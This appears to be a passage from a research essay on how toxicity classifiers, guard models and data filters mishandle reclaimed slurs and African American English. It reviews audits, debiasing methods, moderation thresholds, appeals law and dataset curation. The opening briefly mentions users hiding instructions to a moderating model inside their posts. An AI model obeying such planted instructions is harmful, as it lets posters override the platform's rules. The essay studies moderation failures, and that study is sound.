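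A model might not follow the written rules it is given. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that moderating with such rules is too unstable to rely on alone. Users can hide instructions to the model in their posts, and a platform's rules may conflict with earlier instructions from the model's developer.

Some replacements for Perspective API don't let the platform write the rules. OpenAI's moderation service has thirteen fixed categories, so a customer can't add an exception for reclaimed slurs. Guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma apply a policy given in the prompt, but Hartmann and colleagues point out that this leaves the definition of harm to whoever writes the policy.

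### Telling a model who is speaking

Dorn and colleagues tested Perspective API, the open toxicity classifier Detoxify, and the language models GPT-3.5, LLaMA 2 and Mistral. The language models received the same definition of harm as the annotators. In a second version of the prompt, they were also told that a member of the group had written the post. A third version added four worked examples with explanations.

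The most revealing results concern 464 texts whose wording made it clear that the author belonged to the group. Dorn and colleagues report them as F1 scores, which combine precision (P, the share of flagged texts that are harmful) and recall (R, the share of harmful texts that the system flags):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

No system had an F1 score above 0.24 out of 1. But the published recall figures imply that only 15 of the 464 texts were harmful, and when harmful texts are so rare, a few false positives are enough to produce a low F1. The false positive rates, estimated here from the published precision and recall, are more informative.

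| Model | Post only | Author's group stated | Group stated, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 60% | 35% | 20% |
| LLaMA 2 | 45% | 45% | 15% |
| Mistral | 30% | 10% | 5% |

GPT-3.5 flagged more than half of the harmless texts when it was given only the post, even though the wording showed who was speaking. Adding both information about the author and worked examples cut false positives by at least two thirds in every model. But it also made Mistral miss ten of the fifteen harmful texts, compared with four when it was given only the post.

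These rates would be lower for ordinary posts, because Dorn and colleagues chose tweets that Detoxify rated as highly toxic. They also found that without information about a tweet's author, the choice of slur explained at least 19% of the variation in each language model's scores, but no more than 5% in the annotators' judgments. The models were therefore still reacting partly to the word itself, but less when they had more context.

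### An audit of eight newer systems

Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested possible successors to Perspective API on the 300 posts that Chance and colleagues had collected. Each of three slurs appeared in 100 posts: the n-word, the f-slur and the b-word, an insult for women. At least five members of the relevant community had annotated each post. The majority considered the slur reclaimed in about 59% of the posts, assuming the post's author belonged to that community.

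The systems give different kinds of answers, so Chance and Chang converted them all into "reclaimed" or "derogatory".

| System | Output | Counted as "derogatory" |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard 3 (Meta) | Safe or unsafe, with a hazard category | Unsafe |
| ShieldGemma (Google) | Probability that the text breaks a policy | Above 0.5 |
| WildGuard (Allen Institute for AI) | Whether a request to a chatbot is harmful | Harmful |
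| Omni-Moderation (OpenAI) | Scores for categories such as hate | A separate written answer |
| GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2, WildChat | Written answer | "Derogatory" |
| Perspective API, for comparison | Identity-attack score | Above 0.7 |

They measured agreement with the annotators' majority using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here p₀ is the share of posts on which the system and the majority agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

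WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post, or about 177 of the 300. Its accuracy of 37% implies that it also flagged about 111 of the 123 derogatory posts, so the only posts it let through were about 12 derogatory ones. A system that flags 96% of posts would agree with this majority 41.7% of the time by chance. WildGuard's kappa is therefore (0.37 − 0.417) / (1 − 0.417), or about −0.08.

Across the three slurs, kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. Agreement was highest on the b-word. On the n-word, almost every system did worse than chance, and the best, Llama 3, reached only 0.04. Labelling every post as reclaimed would have been correct 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation beat that figure, and only with a longer prompt that defined the two labels.

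Systems built for moderation did no better overall than general models. LlamaGuard 3 labelled nearly everything it flagged as "hate", whether the slur was used in a reclaimed or derogatory way. Its policy defines hate as content that "demeans or dehumanizes people", which a friendly use of a reclaimed slur does not do, so the model did not reliably apply its own definition.

### What adding definitions changed

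The longer prompt defined "reclaimed" as an expression of pride, camaraderie or shared identity, and "derogatory" as disparaging. It brought GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation and Gemma 2 closer to the annotators but made Llama 3 and WildChat worse. When WildChat also had to choose among eight kinds of context, such as quotation or sarcasm, its accuracy fell from 28% to 5%, below the 12.5% expected from random guessing.

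The definitions also changed the models' explanations. These cited details such as emojis and slang when the prompt had no definitions, but mostly repeated the definitions when it included them, whichever label the model had chosen. "Reclamatory", a word from the longer prompt, became the most characteristic term in explanations of why a use of the n-word was derogatory. Chance and Chang conclude that definitions affect how models justify a decision more than how they reach it.

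However, only the longer prompt told the model to assume that the author belonged to the group, as the annotators had done. Models given the shorter prompt were therefore answering a different question from the annotators. Dorn and colleagues had already found that stating the author's group reduced false positives in two of three models, so this assumption could explain some of the improvement.

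Chance and Chang added a statement to ShieldGemma's policy that reclaimed language is not a violation, and its F1 for recognising reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64. The improvement came mostly from greater leniency rather than better judgment. The average probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts, but it also fell by 0.06 for derogatory ones. For the n-word, it fell by 0.15 for reclaimed posts and 0.13 for derogatory ones. For the b-word, it fell more for derogatory posts than for reclaimed ones.

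An invented example shows how leniency can raise F1. Suppose three reclaimed posts score 0.52, 0.55 and 0.60, and two derogatory posts score 0.58 and 0.90. With a threshold of 0.5, the system flags all five, and its F1 for reclaimed uses is 0. If every score falls by 0.11, the system passes all three reclaimed posts and one derogatory post, and F1 rises to 0.86. The posts are still in the same order, so the system is no better at telling reclaimed uses from derogatory ones.

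In the actual test, a program that labelled every post reclaimed would have had an F1 of 0.74, higher than ShieldGemma's score with the new policy. The f-slur may be a partial exception to this explanation, because the overall falls of 0.13 and 0.06 would be hard to produce unless the added statement had lowered scores for its reclaimed uses considerably more than for its derogatory ones.

### Problems with the audit

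The annotators often disagreed with each other, which limits how well any system could have done. Chance and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 0 means agreement no better than chance. For whether a use was reclaimed, alpha was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.10 for the f-slur and −0.03 for the n-word. For example, one annotator took a tweet about wanting "a lemonade moment" as a reference to Beyoncé, while another thought it made no sense.

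The systems' agreement with the majority was also highest for the b-word and lowest for the n-word. If six people agree no more often than chance, their majority vote is a poor standard, so a kappa near zero is weak evidence about the system. This weakens Chance and Chang's conclusion that the systems are worst at handling Black people's reclaimed language.

The evidence of such a problem is better for Perspective API. Chance and colleagues compared its scores with the share of annotators who wanted each post reported, a measure that doesn't require the annotators to agree. For the n-word, the average gap was 0.42 if the author was Black and 0.14 otherwise. The service gave every post containing the n-word an identity-attack score of at least 0.40, in effect scoring them all as if outsiders had written them. For the f-slur, the gap was about 0.3 whether or not the author belonged to the group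 the slur targets.

The conversion into two labels causes further problems. Chance and Chang counted a use as derogatory if annotators said it was neither of two kinds of reclamation. But a post about cigarettes is also neither, so a guard model that correctly passed it would be marked wrong. A post can also contain a reclaimed slur and break a rule for another reason, such as a threat. The annotators' answers about whether they wanted a moderation model to report the post were more suitable, but the audit did not use them as its standard.

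Some systems were tested on a task they were not designed for. WildGuard's developers built it mainly to check conversations with chatbots, and it may have flagged a standalone tweet because it treated the tweet as a request. Its result is good evidence against using it unchanged on a social platform, but not against using it to check chatbot conversations. Chance and Chang also describe LlamaGuard 3 as impossible to steer with a prompt, which is hard to reconcile with Hartmann and colleagues' description of Llama Guard as a model that follows a policy given in the prompt.

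The results for OpenAI's moderation service are the hardest to interpret. The service returns scores, but Chance and Chang report that it also wrote labels and explanations through an "integrated configuration", and they don't explain how a scoring service could do this. The written answers were much like GPT-4o's, so a general model may have produced them. The scores are a safer guide to what customers would see. Many reclaimed posts received raised scores for hate or harassment, while many derogatory uses of the b-word scored close to zero.

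Three hundred posts are also too few for precise comparisons between slurs. Chance and colleagues selected posts that Detoxify rated as either highly toxic or not toxic, so the sample does not represent ordinary use. GPT-4o, the strongest general model in the audit, dates from 2024, and the other three are small open models. The audit shows that several available systems handle reclaimed slurs badly, but its kappa values are a poor estimate of how well current language models handle them.

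### Newer models and author profiles

*MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 19 teams tried to detect reclaimed LGBTQ terms in 4,983 posts. The scores below are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for reclaimed and other uses.

| Language | Posts labelled reclaimed | Annotators' agreement (alpha) | Best score from text | Best score with author's biography |
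|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 19% | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Spanish | 15% | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| English | 9% | 0.16 | 0.64 | Not tested |

Systems did best in the language where people agreed most, which again suggests that disagreement limits the achievable score. The Italian result is less impressive because a system could do well just by recognising particular words, since some words in the test posts were always reclaimed and others almost never. Some of the English labels are odd. For example, one post labelled as reclaimed is by someone who uses a slur for trans people only when talking about work on cars.

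Torres-León, Cardoso-Moreno and colleagues (2026) won in English using Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku, a database of reclaimed terms and a search for similar examples. In Italian, the same team scored 0.79. A much smaller model that the organisers had trained specifically for the task scored 0.87, so the larger model's general ability did not yet make up for training on relevant examples.

More than half of the systems entered both with and without biographies did worse with them, and the largest gain was about 0.03. Biographies should help if the systems lack information about the speaker, and several teams blamed the poor results on uninformative ones, such as "Music lover" or "Madrid". Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, had a language model guess from each tweet and biography whether the author seemed to belong to or support the LGBTQ community. They trained a second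 model on those guesses and combined it with an ordinary classifier, but this did not improve results in Italian or Spanish.

*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tests more recent models, including DeepSeek Flash and MiniMax M3.1 Flash, on HateCheck, a set of hate speech examples. HateCheck's 81 templates about reclaimed slurs cover only certain groups, so they are unsuitable for comparisons that swap one group's name for another. None of these studies tests the strongest models of late 2026 on reclaimed slurs. Those models probably make fewer mistakes about slang, lyrics and clues in the wording, but they still can't determine who wrote a post if nothing in the prompt reveals it.

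Chance and colleagues oppose predicting authors' identities to improve moderation, because it would support surveillance. Tedeschini and Fasulo used such predictions only in training and did not report on individuals, but they also acknowledge risks to privacy and of stereotyping. A system that relied on users' profiles instead would work worst for people who have reason not to state their identity, such as a gay teenager who has not come out to his family.

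## Remedies in moderation

### Changing the examples

Developers first tried to correct toxicity classifiers by changing their training data. At Jigsaw, Dixon and colleagues reduced the variation in false positive rates between identity terms by about 29% by adding only 4,620 Wikipedia passages. They added enough passages containing each identity term that, at each comment length, the term was no more common in toxic comments than in others. They assumed the passages were harmless, and a check of 1,000 found that 99.5% were. Overall accuracy barely changed, with AUC falling from 0.960 to 0.959.

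Jigsaw then used the method in Perspective API. Borkan and colleagues compared the first version of its toxicity classifier with the sixth, which was trained with added examples. They calculated how often a harmless sentence naming a group got a lower toxicity score than a toxic sentence from the rest of the test set. This rose from 57% to 84% for "gay" and from 43% to 91% for "homosexual". But harmless sentences with "gay" still scored higher than other harmless sentences about 97% of the time.

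On real comments, the improvement was mostly in short ones, where Jigsaw had added the most examples. Results for comments about Black and Asian people did not improve, and Jigsaw had added no examples for those groups. The method's main weakness is that it helps only the groups a developer has thought of. But it takes little effort, and a developer who learns of another affected word can repeat it within days.

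A developer can also copy each training example and swap the identity term. Park, Shin and Fung (2018), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, did this with gendered words in 18,000 tweets, because a classifier trained on the originals had labelled "You are a good woman" sexist. In one classifier, the difference between the false positive rates for men and women fell from 26 percentage points to 10, and AUC on the original test fell from 0.906 to 0.898. This classifier still made many mistakes on the simple sentences used to measure bias, ranking an abusive sentence above a harmless one only 68% of the time, compared with 64% before.

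Garg and colleagues compared swapping with two other methods. Blindness replaces every identity term with the same placeholder, so the classifier knows that a comment mentions a group but not which one. Counterfactual logit pairing penalises the classifier during training for scoring a comment and its swapped version differently:

training loss = prediction error + λ × difference between the two scores

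The developer chooses λ, which sets the strength of the penalty. The table shows the resulting toxicity scores.

| Sentence | Original classifier | Swapped copies added | Blindness | Penalty (λ = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some people are gay | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| Some people are straight | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.61 | 0.14 |

Blindness treats the two sentences equally, but a platform that removed everything scoring above 0.5 would remove both. The penalty gives the best scores here, and none of the methods noticeably changed overall AUC. But among toxic comments containing identity terms, the classifier trained with the penalty missed 83 that the original had caught, and caught only 20 that the original had missed.

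In 27 of those 83 comments, the choice of group affected whether the comment was abusive. For instance, "That's so gay" is a common insult, while "That's so straight" is not. Garg and colleagues tried applying the penalty only to harmless comments, but the classifier still learned to treat identity terms alike in toxic comments. The penalty also did little for terms left out of training. For those terms, the average difference between swapped versions of harmless comments fell only from 0.091 to 0.076.

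### Hiding the dialect

These methods don't help with African American English (AAE), because a dialect is not a single word that a developer can swap. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, instead tried to stop a classifier from detecting the dialect at all. Their system has three parts. An encoder turns a tweet into numbers, a classifier uses the numbers to judge whether the tweet is abusive, and an adversary uses the same numbers to guess whether it is in AAE. After ordinary training, the researchers alternate between improving the adversary and adjusting the other two parts to reduce

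loss = α × error in judging abuse + (1 − α) × distance of the adversary's guess from 50%

If the adversary can only guess the dialect, the numbers contain little information about it. Xia and colleagues set α to 0.05, which gives most of the weight to hiding the dialect.

On one dataset, the share of harmless AAE tweets that the classifier flagged as abusive fell from 20.9% to 17.7%, and accuracy fell from 81.2% to 80.3%. On another, the false positive rate for AAE tweets rose from 38.3% to 42.6%. This rise is weak evidence because it amounts to about two tweets. Annotators had labelled 97% of that dataset's AAE tweets as toxic, which left only 49 harmless ones in the test. The labelling is a more serious problem than the small sample, because a classifier can hardly learn what harmless AAE looks like from data in which almost no AAE is labelled harmless.

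Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, tested whether other automatic methods would do better. Debiased training pairs the full classifier with a simple model that is given only a tweet's likely dialect. This is meant to make the full classifier rely less on dialect, and the simple model is discarded after training. Data filtering keeps only some of the training examples. The most successful filter kept the third that were hardest for a classifier to learn, on the theory that shortcuts such as "AAE means abuse" work best on the easy ones.

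Zhou and colleagues corrected some of the toxicity labels on tweets in African American English. They had GPT-3 translate the tweets labelled toxic into White-aligned English. If a classifier judged the translation harmless, they changed the original tweet's label to non-toxic. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels. In a sample of 50 changes, the researchers agreed with 84%.

| Method | False positive rate on AAE tweets | Black users' tweets flagged | White users' tweets flagged |
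|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% |
| Debiased training | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% |
| Hardest third of the data | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% |
| Corrected labels | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% |

Training on the hardest third of the examples reduced false positives on African American English (AAE) but barely changed the gap between Black and white users, which went from 5.4 percentage points to 5.3. Correcting the labels reduced the gap to 3.7 points. Another filter reduced it to 4.3 points but did not reduce false positives on AAE.

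Zhou and colleagues explain that debiasing methods had worked in tasks where the labels were mostly right but models had learned shortcuts to predict them. In toxicity data, many of the labels are biased, so a classifier that learns them perfectly will repeat the annotators' mistakes. When Zhou and colleagues used debiased training to reduce the effect of swear words, false positives on tweets containing them fell from 64.7% to 43.7%, but accuracy also fell, from 94.2% to 89.7%, and the classifier flagged more harmless tweets that mentioned minority groups.

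The comparison favours relabelling somewhat, because every correction changed a label from toxic to non-toxic. A classifier trained on the new labels was bound to flag less AAE as toxic, including abuse written in it. GPT-3 also replaced the n-word with "guy" in one tweet, so the classifier scored a different sentence. Zhou and colleagues present the experiment as an illustration, warn against using it in practice, and recommend recruiting AAE speakers to label the data.

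### Whose labels count

The cheapest way to improve the labels is to tell annotators a tweet's likely dialect. In an experiment by Sap and colleagues, annotators who were told this were less likely to call AAE tweets offensive. Knowing the dialect could also make annotators excuse real abuse. A developer could check for this by asking AAE speakers to judge a sample of the tweets whose labels changed.

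Recruiting all the annotators from the affected group costs more and doesn't establish one correct label for each post. Community members often disagreed about the reclaimed slurs in the posts that Chance and Chang used. If a developer takes a majority vote, the outvoted members have no influence on the classifier.

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) preserve disagreement among annotators with a system that learns to predict how each one would rate a new comment. A moderator specifies the make-up of a jury, such as six women and six men, half of them Black. The system fills the seats at random with matching annotators, predicts their ratings and averages them. It repeats this with 100 juries and takes the median result.

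An invented example shows how the choice of jury can decide a case. Suppose a jury of twelve removes a post if its average toxicity rating is at least 1 on a scale from 0 to 4. Suppose also that gay jurors rate a friendly use of the f-slur 0.5 on average, and the others rate it 1.8. With two gay jurors, the average is 1.58 and the post comes down. The post stays up only if at least eight jurors are gay. With exactly eight, the average is 0.93.

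Gordon and colleagues trained the system on 107,620 comments, each rated by five of 17,280 annotators. Compared with an ordinary classifier, which makes one prediction for everyone, it reduced the average error in predicting an individual's rating from 0.90 to 0.61, and for Black annotators from 1.12 to 0.65. A version given the annotators' groups but not their individual histories reduced the average error only to 0.81. People's ratings therefore depended on much more than race, gender and politics, which is a reason not to treat a few recruits as representatives of their group.

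The researchers also asked moderators from Discord, Reddit and Twitch to design juries, and analysed sixteen of them. The juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members as the original data implied, and they changed 13.6% of the ordinary classifier's decisions. Changes were most common on comments that annotators disagreed about. The study did not test whether the new decisions were better, and it would be hard to define a better decision without first choosing a jury.

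A platform could choose a jury of bigots, or use a jury to avoid blame for its own decisions. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge both risks and recommend publishing the jury's composition so that users can challenge it. Ordinary classifiers also reflect a particular set of annotators, whom users can rarely identify. Privacy is a harder problem, because the system needs to know annotators' race, gender or sexuality, and someone might be able to recover that information. Annotators can at least be asked for consent before they start work.

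### Moving the threshold

A platform that buys a moderation service usually can't retrain it, but it can choose the score at which it removes a post. Hartmann and colleagues recommend that providers give customers better guidance on this choice. Suppose that a classifier gives these scores to twenty posts:

| Subject | Harmless posts | Abusive posts |
|---|---|---|
| Gay people | 0.20, 0.40, 0.55, 0.65, 0.75 | 0.45, 0.60, 0.70, 0.85, 0.95 |
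| Straight people | 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.25, 0.35 | 0.40, 0.55, 0.65, 0.75, 0.90 |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 has the following effect:

| Threshold | Harmless posts about gay people removed | Abuse of gay people missed | Harmless posts about straight people removed | Abuse of straight people missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 0.8 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

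The higher threshold stops the removal of harmless posts about gay people but leaves up three times as much abuse of them. It also leaves up more abuse of straight people, without benefiting anyone who writes about them.

Separate thresholds would help here with posts about straight people, which the classifier sorts without mistakes at 0.38. For posts about gay people, every possible threshold produces at least three mistakes because the scores of harmless and abusive posts overlap. Borkan and colleagues distinguish between these problems. If a classifier scores all posts about a group too high but still ranks them correctly, a separate threshold can correct the error. If its scores don't separate harmless posts about the group from abusive ones, only a better classifier will help.

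A platform can guess a post's subject from its words, but thresholds meant to protect Black or gay writers require it to know who the writers are. Most people never tell a platform their race or sexuality. Inferring race from dialect would miss Black users who write in other varieties of English and include white users who imitate African American English (AAE). Someone who wanted to post abuse could also adopt a few features of AAE to get the more lenient threshold.

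The law is another obstacle. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation forbids processing data that reveals a person's racial origin or sexual orientation unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this protection covers information from which someone could infer a person's sexual orientation. In the United States, applying different rules to users because of their race could lead to discrimination claims. Defenders of separate thresholds can reply that a single threshold already treats groups differently, as the example shows. A safer use of identity data is to test the system on posts by volunteers who have stated their identity, then improve the classifier or choose a better threshold for everyone.

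A platform can also have people review the uncertain cases. If the platform in the example removed posts scoring above 0.8 and sent those between 0.5 and 0.8 to moderators, the moderators would review five of the ten posts about gay people and three of the ten about straight people. This would prevent many mistakes if the moderators judged well, but it would cost money, and harmless posts about gay people would wait for review more often than those about straight people.

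### Exceptions and appeals

Human reviewers can apply an exception that depends on context, though not always reliably. Meta's hate speech rules have long allowed people to use slurs about themselves or in an empowering way. In 2022 the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, ruled on a case about this exception. An Instagram account about queer life in Arab culture had posted pictures of Arabic words used as insults for men seen as effeminate. The caption explained that the author did not condone the insults and wanted to reclaim their power.

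Five moderators reviewed the post. The first left it up, the second removed it, and the third restored it after the author appealed. The fourth removed it again after another report, and the fifth upheld that decision on appeal. Meta accepted that the removal was a mistake only after the author went to the Board, which agreed that the exception clearly applied. Three of the five reviewers had therefore misapplied a written rule, even though the caption stated the author's purpose. Adding an exception to a policy achieves little if reviewers lack the time, training or language knowledge to apply it. One post is not enough to tell how often this happens.

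A platform that makes exceptions for self-reference will miss some abuse, because some abusive users will pretend to belong to the group. But much of the abuse is aimed at another person, and a moderator who can see the conversation can often tell whether a user is directing a slur at someone else or describing himself, without checking anyone's identity.

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied to most online services since February 2024, gives users some rights when moderators or classifiers make mistakes. Under Article 17, a service that removes a post or reduces its visibility must normally send the person who posted it a statement of reasons. The statement must name the rule or law, describe the facts, say whether software made the decision, and explain how to challenge it. Article 20 requires online platforms, except small companies, to accept complaints free of charge for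 at least six months after a decision. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up. Software alone may not decide these complaints. Users who remain dissatisfied can go to a certified outside body under Article 21, but its decisions do not bind the platform.

These duties directly help only the people who use them. A writer whose post is about this week's news gains little from winning an appeal next month, and a gay teenager may not want to explain a post about his sexuality to a stranger. Appeals can still help other users if the platform studies the successful ones, because each provides a correctly labelled example for training the next classifier. The Act also requires platforms to report the accuracy of their automated moderation, and the largest must break the figures down by official EU language. It doesn't require figures by dialect or by group, so a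 platform could comply without finding out that it removes too many posts by Black users.

### Removing less

In January 2025, Meta stopped searching automatically for less serious violations and began acting on them only after a user reported them. It also began to require more confidence before removing a post. Some statements it had previously banned were allowed, including claims that gay or transgender people are mentally ill.

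In its integrity report for the first quarter of 2025, Meta reported about half as many enforcement mistakes in the United States as in the previous quarter. On Facebook, the estimated share of content views that were of bullying and harassment rose slightly, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that Meta wrongly removed far fewer posts and left up a little more abuse.

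However, these figures are poor evidence about marginalised users. A company that removes half as many posts will make half as many wrongful removals even if its judgment is no better. The figures also aren't broken down by group. And the new rules changed what counts as an error. Leaving up a post that called gay people mentally ill would have been an error in December 2024, but was correct under the rules in force by February 2025. Gay users could see more such posts without any increase in Meta's measured errors. In a survey of about 7,000 users by UltraViolet, GLAAD and other campaign groups, most respondents reported more harmful content after the change, but people who had seen abuse were probably more likely to take part.

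Supporters of Meta's change could reply that the old system also failed marginalised users, as the Arabic case shows, and that fewer automatic removals should mean fewer posts about gay life being wrongly removed. That is plausible, but raising the thresholds for automatic removal would have achieved this without permitting new insults.

### Letting users decide

A platform can moderate a reclaimed slur differently for people who disagree about it. On Reddit, volunteer moderators add their own rules to the company's, so a forum for gay men can allow the f-slur among members while another forum bans it. Bluesky, a social network, lets users subscribe to independent services that label posts. Users then choose whether each label hides a post, adds a warning or has no effect. Jury learning could work in a similar way. Gordon and colleagues describe an imaginary news site whose users agree on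 a jury with four seats reserved according to the article's subject. For articles about LGBTQ rights, for example, those seats go to LGBTQ jurors.

Moderation by communities and individuals gives the people who know a community's language more influence, but also more work, often unpaid. Hiding abuse from its target doesn't stop others from reading it or acting on it. A platform can reduce this problem by banning threats and targeted harassment everywhere and leaving only disputed language to communities and individuals.

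User settings can also cause over-moderation that is hard to see. If thousands of people choose a filter that hides every post with the f-slur, a gay essayist who uses the word loses those readers even though the platform has removed nothing. He may receive no statement of reasons and have no decision to appeal.

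## Remedies in training data

Fixing a moderation system does not restore pages that a filter deleted before training. For the training data, Bender and colleagues recommended choosing text deliberately and collecting only as much as developers could document. Two teams have tried parts of this approach in building large public datasets. The ROOTS team, which assembled the training data for the language model BLOOM, chose most of its sources by hand. The Dolma team relied mostly on a filtered web crawl but published its filtering methods.

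### Three kinds of documentation

Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell had each helped to design a standard form of documentation before they co-wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots". In 2018, Gebru and co-authors proposed the datasheet, a list of questions about why someone made a dataset, what is in it, how they collected and cleaned it, and who should use it. The same year, Bender and Batya Friedman designed the data statement for language datasets. It records which varieties of a language a dataset contains, who the speakers and annotators were, and why the makers chose these texts. In 2019, Mitchell and co-authors proposed the model card, which describes a finished model's intended uses and reports its test results separately for different groups.

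| Document | Relevant entry | What it would have revealed about C4's blocklist |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Cleaning steps, and whether the makers kept the raw data | The list itself, and whether anyone could compare C4 before and after |
| Data statement | Language varieties and speakers | That nobody knew how much African American English (AAE) C4 contained |
| Model card | Test results by group | Poorer results on AAE, if the developers had tested for them |

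C4's makers named their word list, but researchers needed the unfiltered text to measure how much AAE the list removed. The datasheet's question about raw data is therefore the most useful of these entries, although none of the three forms includes a question about how many pages each filter removed or whose pages they were.

### ROOTS and BLOOM

BigScience was a year-long research project that began in May 2021 and brought together more than a thousand participants. They wanted to train a model of GPT-3's size on better documented and more representative text. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier et al., 2023) describes the resulting dataset, which contains 1.6 terabytes of text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages.

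Participants in the BigScience workshop selected the sources for 62% of the ROOTS corpus. They worked with groups such as Masakhane, which works on African languages, and LatinX in AI to compile a catalogue of 252 sources at a series of hackathons. Three or more fluent speakers could add a language if they agreed to choose its sources and guide its processing. Many of the sources were existing datasets, so this part of the corpus still relied partly on web crawling. For example, a Chinese web corpus called WuDao supplied much of the Chinese text.

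Participants also suggested websites, particularly from countries that are underrepresented in most datasets. Together with sites from the catalogue, these came to 614 web domains, and the team extracted text from 539 of them. After cleaning the text, the team dropped every domain with less than two megabytes remaining, which reduced the total to 147. Two megabytes is more than 300,000 words of English, so a gay essayist's personal website would almost certainly have been too small, even if a participant had recommended it.

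The other 38% came from OSCAR, a collection of web pages based on Common Crawl. These pages needed filtering, so the team asked native speakers of 13 languages to set the filters. A tool showed the speakers which documents each setting would remove, so they could adjust the settings. Together the filters removed 5.2% of documents in Basque, 17.2% in English and 48.8% in Bengali. These differences may reflect the quality of the pages as well as the speakers' choices.

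The filter for pornography was very different from C4's blocklist. It calculated

flagged word ratio = flagged words / all words

and removed a document only if the ratio exceeded the threshold for its language. Native speakers drew up the lists under strict instructions. They were to keep only words that people always use in a pornographic sense, and to leave out insults, words about race or sexual orientation, and anything with a medical or everyday use. The f-slur and "sex" would both fail these tests, so neither the essay nor a page about contraception would be at risk from them. The filter removed about 1% of documents in each language.

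The filtering of ROOTS was not meant to remove hate speech, so the corpus may contain abuse that C4's list would have caught. One filter removed text that a small model trained on Wikipedia predicted very badly, and it could remove the AAE dialogue that the essayist wrote for his grandmother. Native speakers set the filter's threshold leniently to limit Wikipedia's influence, but they set one threshold for all of English, and the procedure did not require any of them to speak AAE.

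### What the choice of sources cost

BigScience used OSCAR partly because its chosen sources supplied only about two thirds of the text it needed for its computing budget. Even with OSCAR, ROOTS contained only about 341 billion tokens, while Olmo 3's developers used up to 17 times as many.

Participants also could not select text that nobody had digitised. African languages in the Niger-Congo family received much attention but supplied only 0.4 gigabytes, or 0.025% of the corpus. Laurençon and colleagues acknowledge that their reliance on fairly large digital sources "still over-represents privileged voices and language varieties".

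BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters, was evaluated in English on HELM, a broad set of tests from Stanford University. It was about as accurate as the original GPT-3 but less accurate than newer English-only models such as Meta's OPT. It was among the best models on HELM's fairness measure, which tests whether a model stays accurate when, for example, words are replaced with their African American English equivalents. Its bias score was average, and its output was slightly more toxic than average.

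These results are a poor test of curation, because BLOOM also differed from its competitors in other ways. Only 30% of its training text was in English, and it had too little data for its size. It was trained on 366 billion tokens, about a tenth of the 3.5 trillion it needed under a 2022 rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter. To isolate the effect of choosing sources by hand, someone would have to train the same model on an equal amount of ordinary web text in the same languages. BLOOM still shows that a large model trained mostly on chosen sources can be useful.

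BigScience's efforts to respect rights also made its corpus harder to inspect. It asked some owners, including the newspaper *Le Monde*, for permission and kept a record of each source. But it could distribute only 223 of the 498 datasets because of licences, privacy risks and agreements with owners. Researchers had to apply for access to the rest.

### Dolma's check on dialects

Dolma, from the Allen Institute for AI, contains about nine times as many tokens as ROOTS. Dolma's developers tested their toxicity classifier on different dialects, which Stranisci and Hardmeier single out as a rare attempt to check whether a filter harms under-represented groups. Such a test can reveal a problem before developers delete anything, and it needs only a modest collection of texts in each dialect.

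The choice of threshold matters as much as the classifier. For *Dolma*, Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) trained two small classifiers, one for hate and one for sexual content, on comments published by Jigsaw. They compared two thresholds by training models with 1.2 billion parameters on the filtered text.

| Threshold | Text removed | Models' test scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.5–7.3% | Generally lower |
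| 0.0004 | 29.1–34.9% | Generally higher |

The developers chose 0.4, although it gave worse results, because the stricter filter would have left them with too little text. The looser filter probably kept many harmless pages about gay people, since classifiers trained on similar comments have treated the word "gay" as more harmful than it is. But a team with plenty of text would not have the same reason to be lenient, and the developers themselves planned to start with more web pages next time and filter more strictly.

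Dolma's filters removed individual sentences from web pages, whereas C4's blocklist removed whole documents. An essay whose author calls himself the f-slur might therefore stay in the data without that sentence, and a model would learn nothing from it about reclaiming the word.

A dialect test of one classifier also leaves the other filters unexamined. Soldaini and colleagues were surprised to find that their filters removed mostly different text, so the losses added up. For Reddit, they excluded 26,123 forums that were banned or sexually explicit, including any forum where more than 10% of posts carried a "not safe for work" tag. A forum where gay men discuss sexual health could exceed that limit without containing any pornography.

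### What companies now disclose

Few developers have followed Dolma's example. In the reports that Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed, early models such as BERT had no filter for harmful text. After Bender and colleagues' paper, several teams built and published filters, and some completed full datasheets and model cards. More recent reports often keep the headings of these forms but fill them with generic descriptions, while developers put more of their effort into safety training after pretraining.

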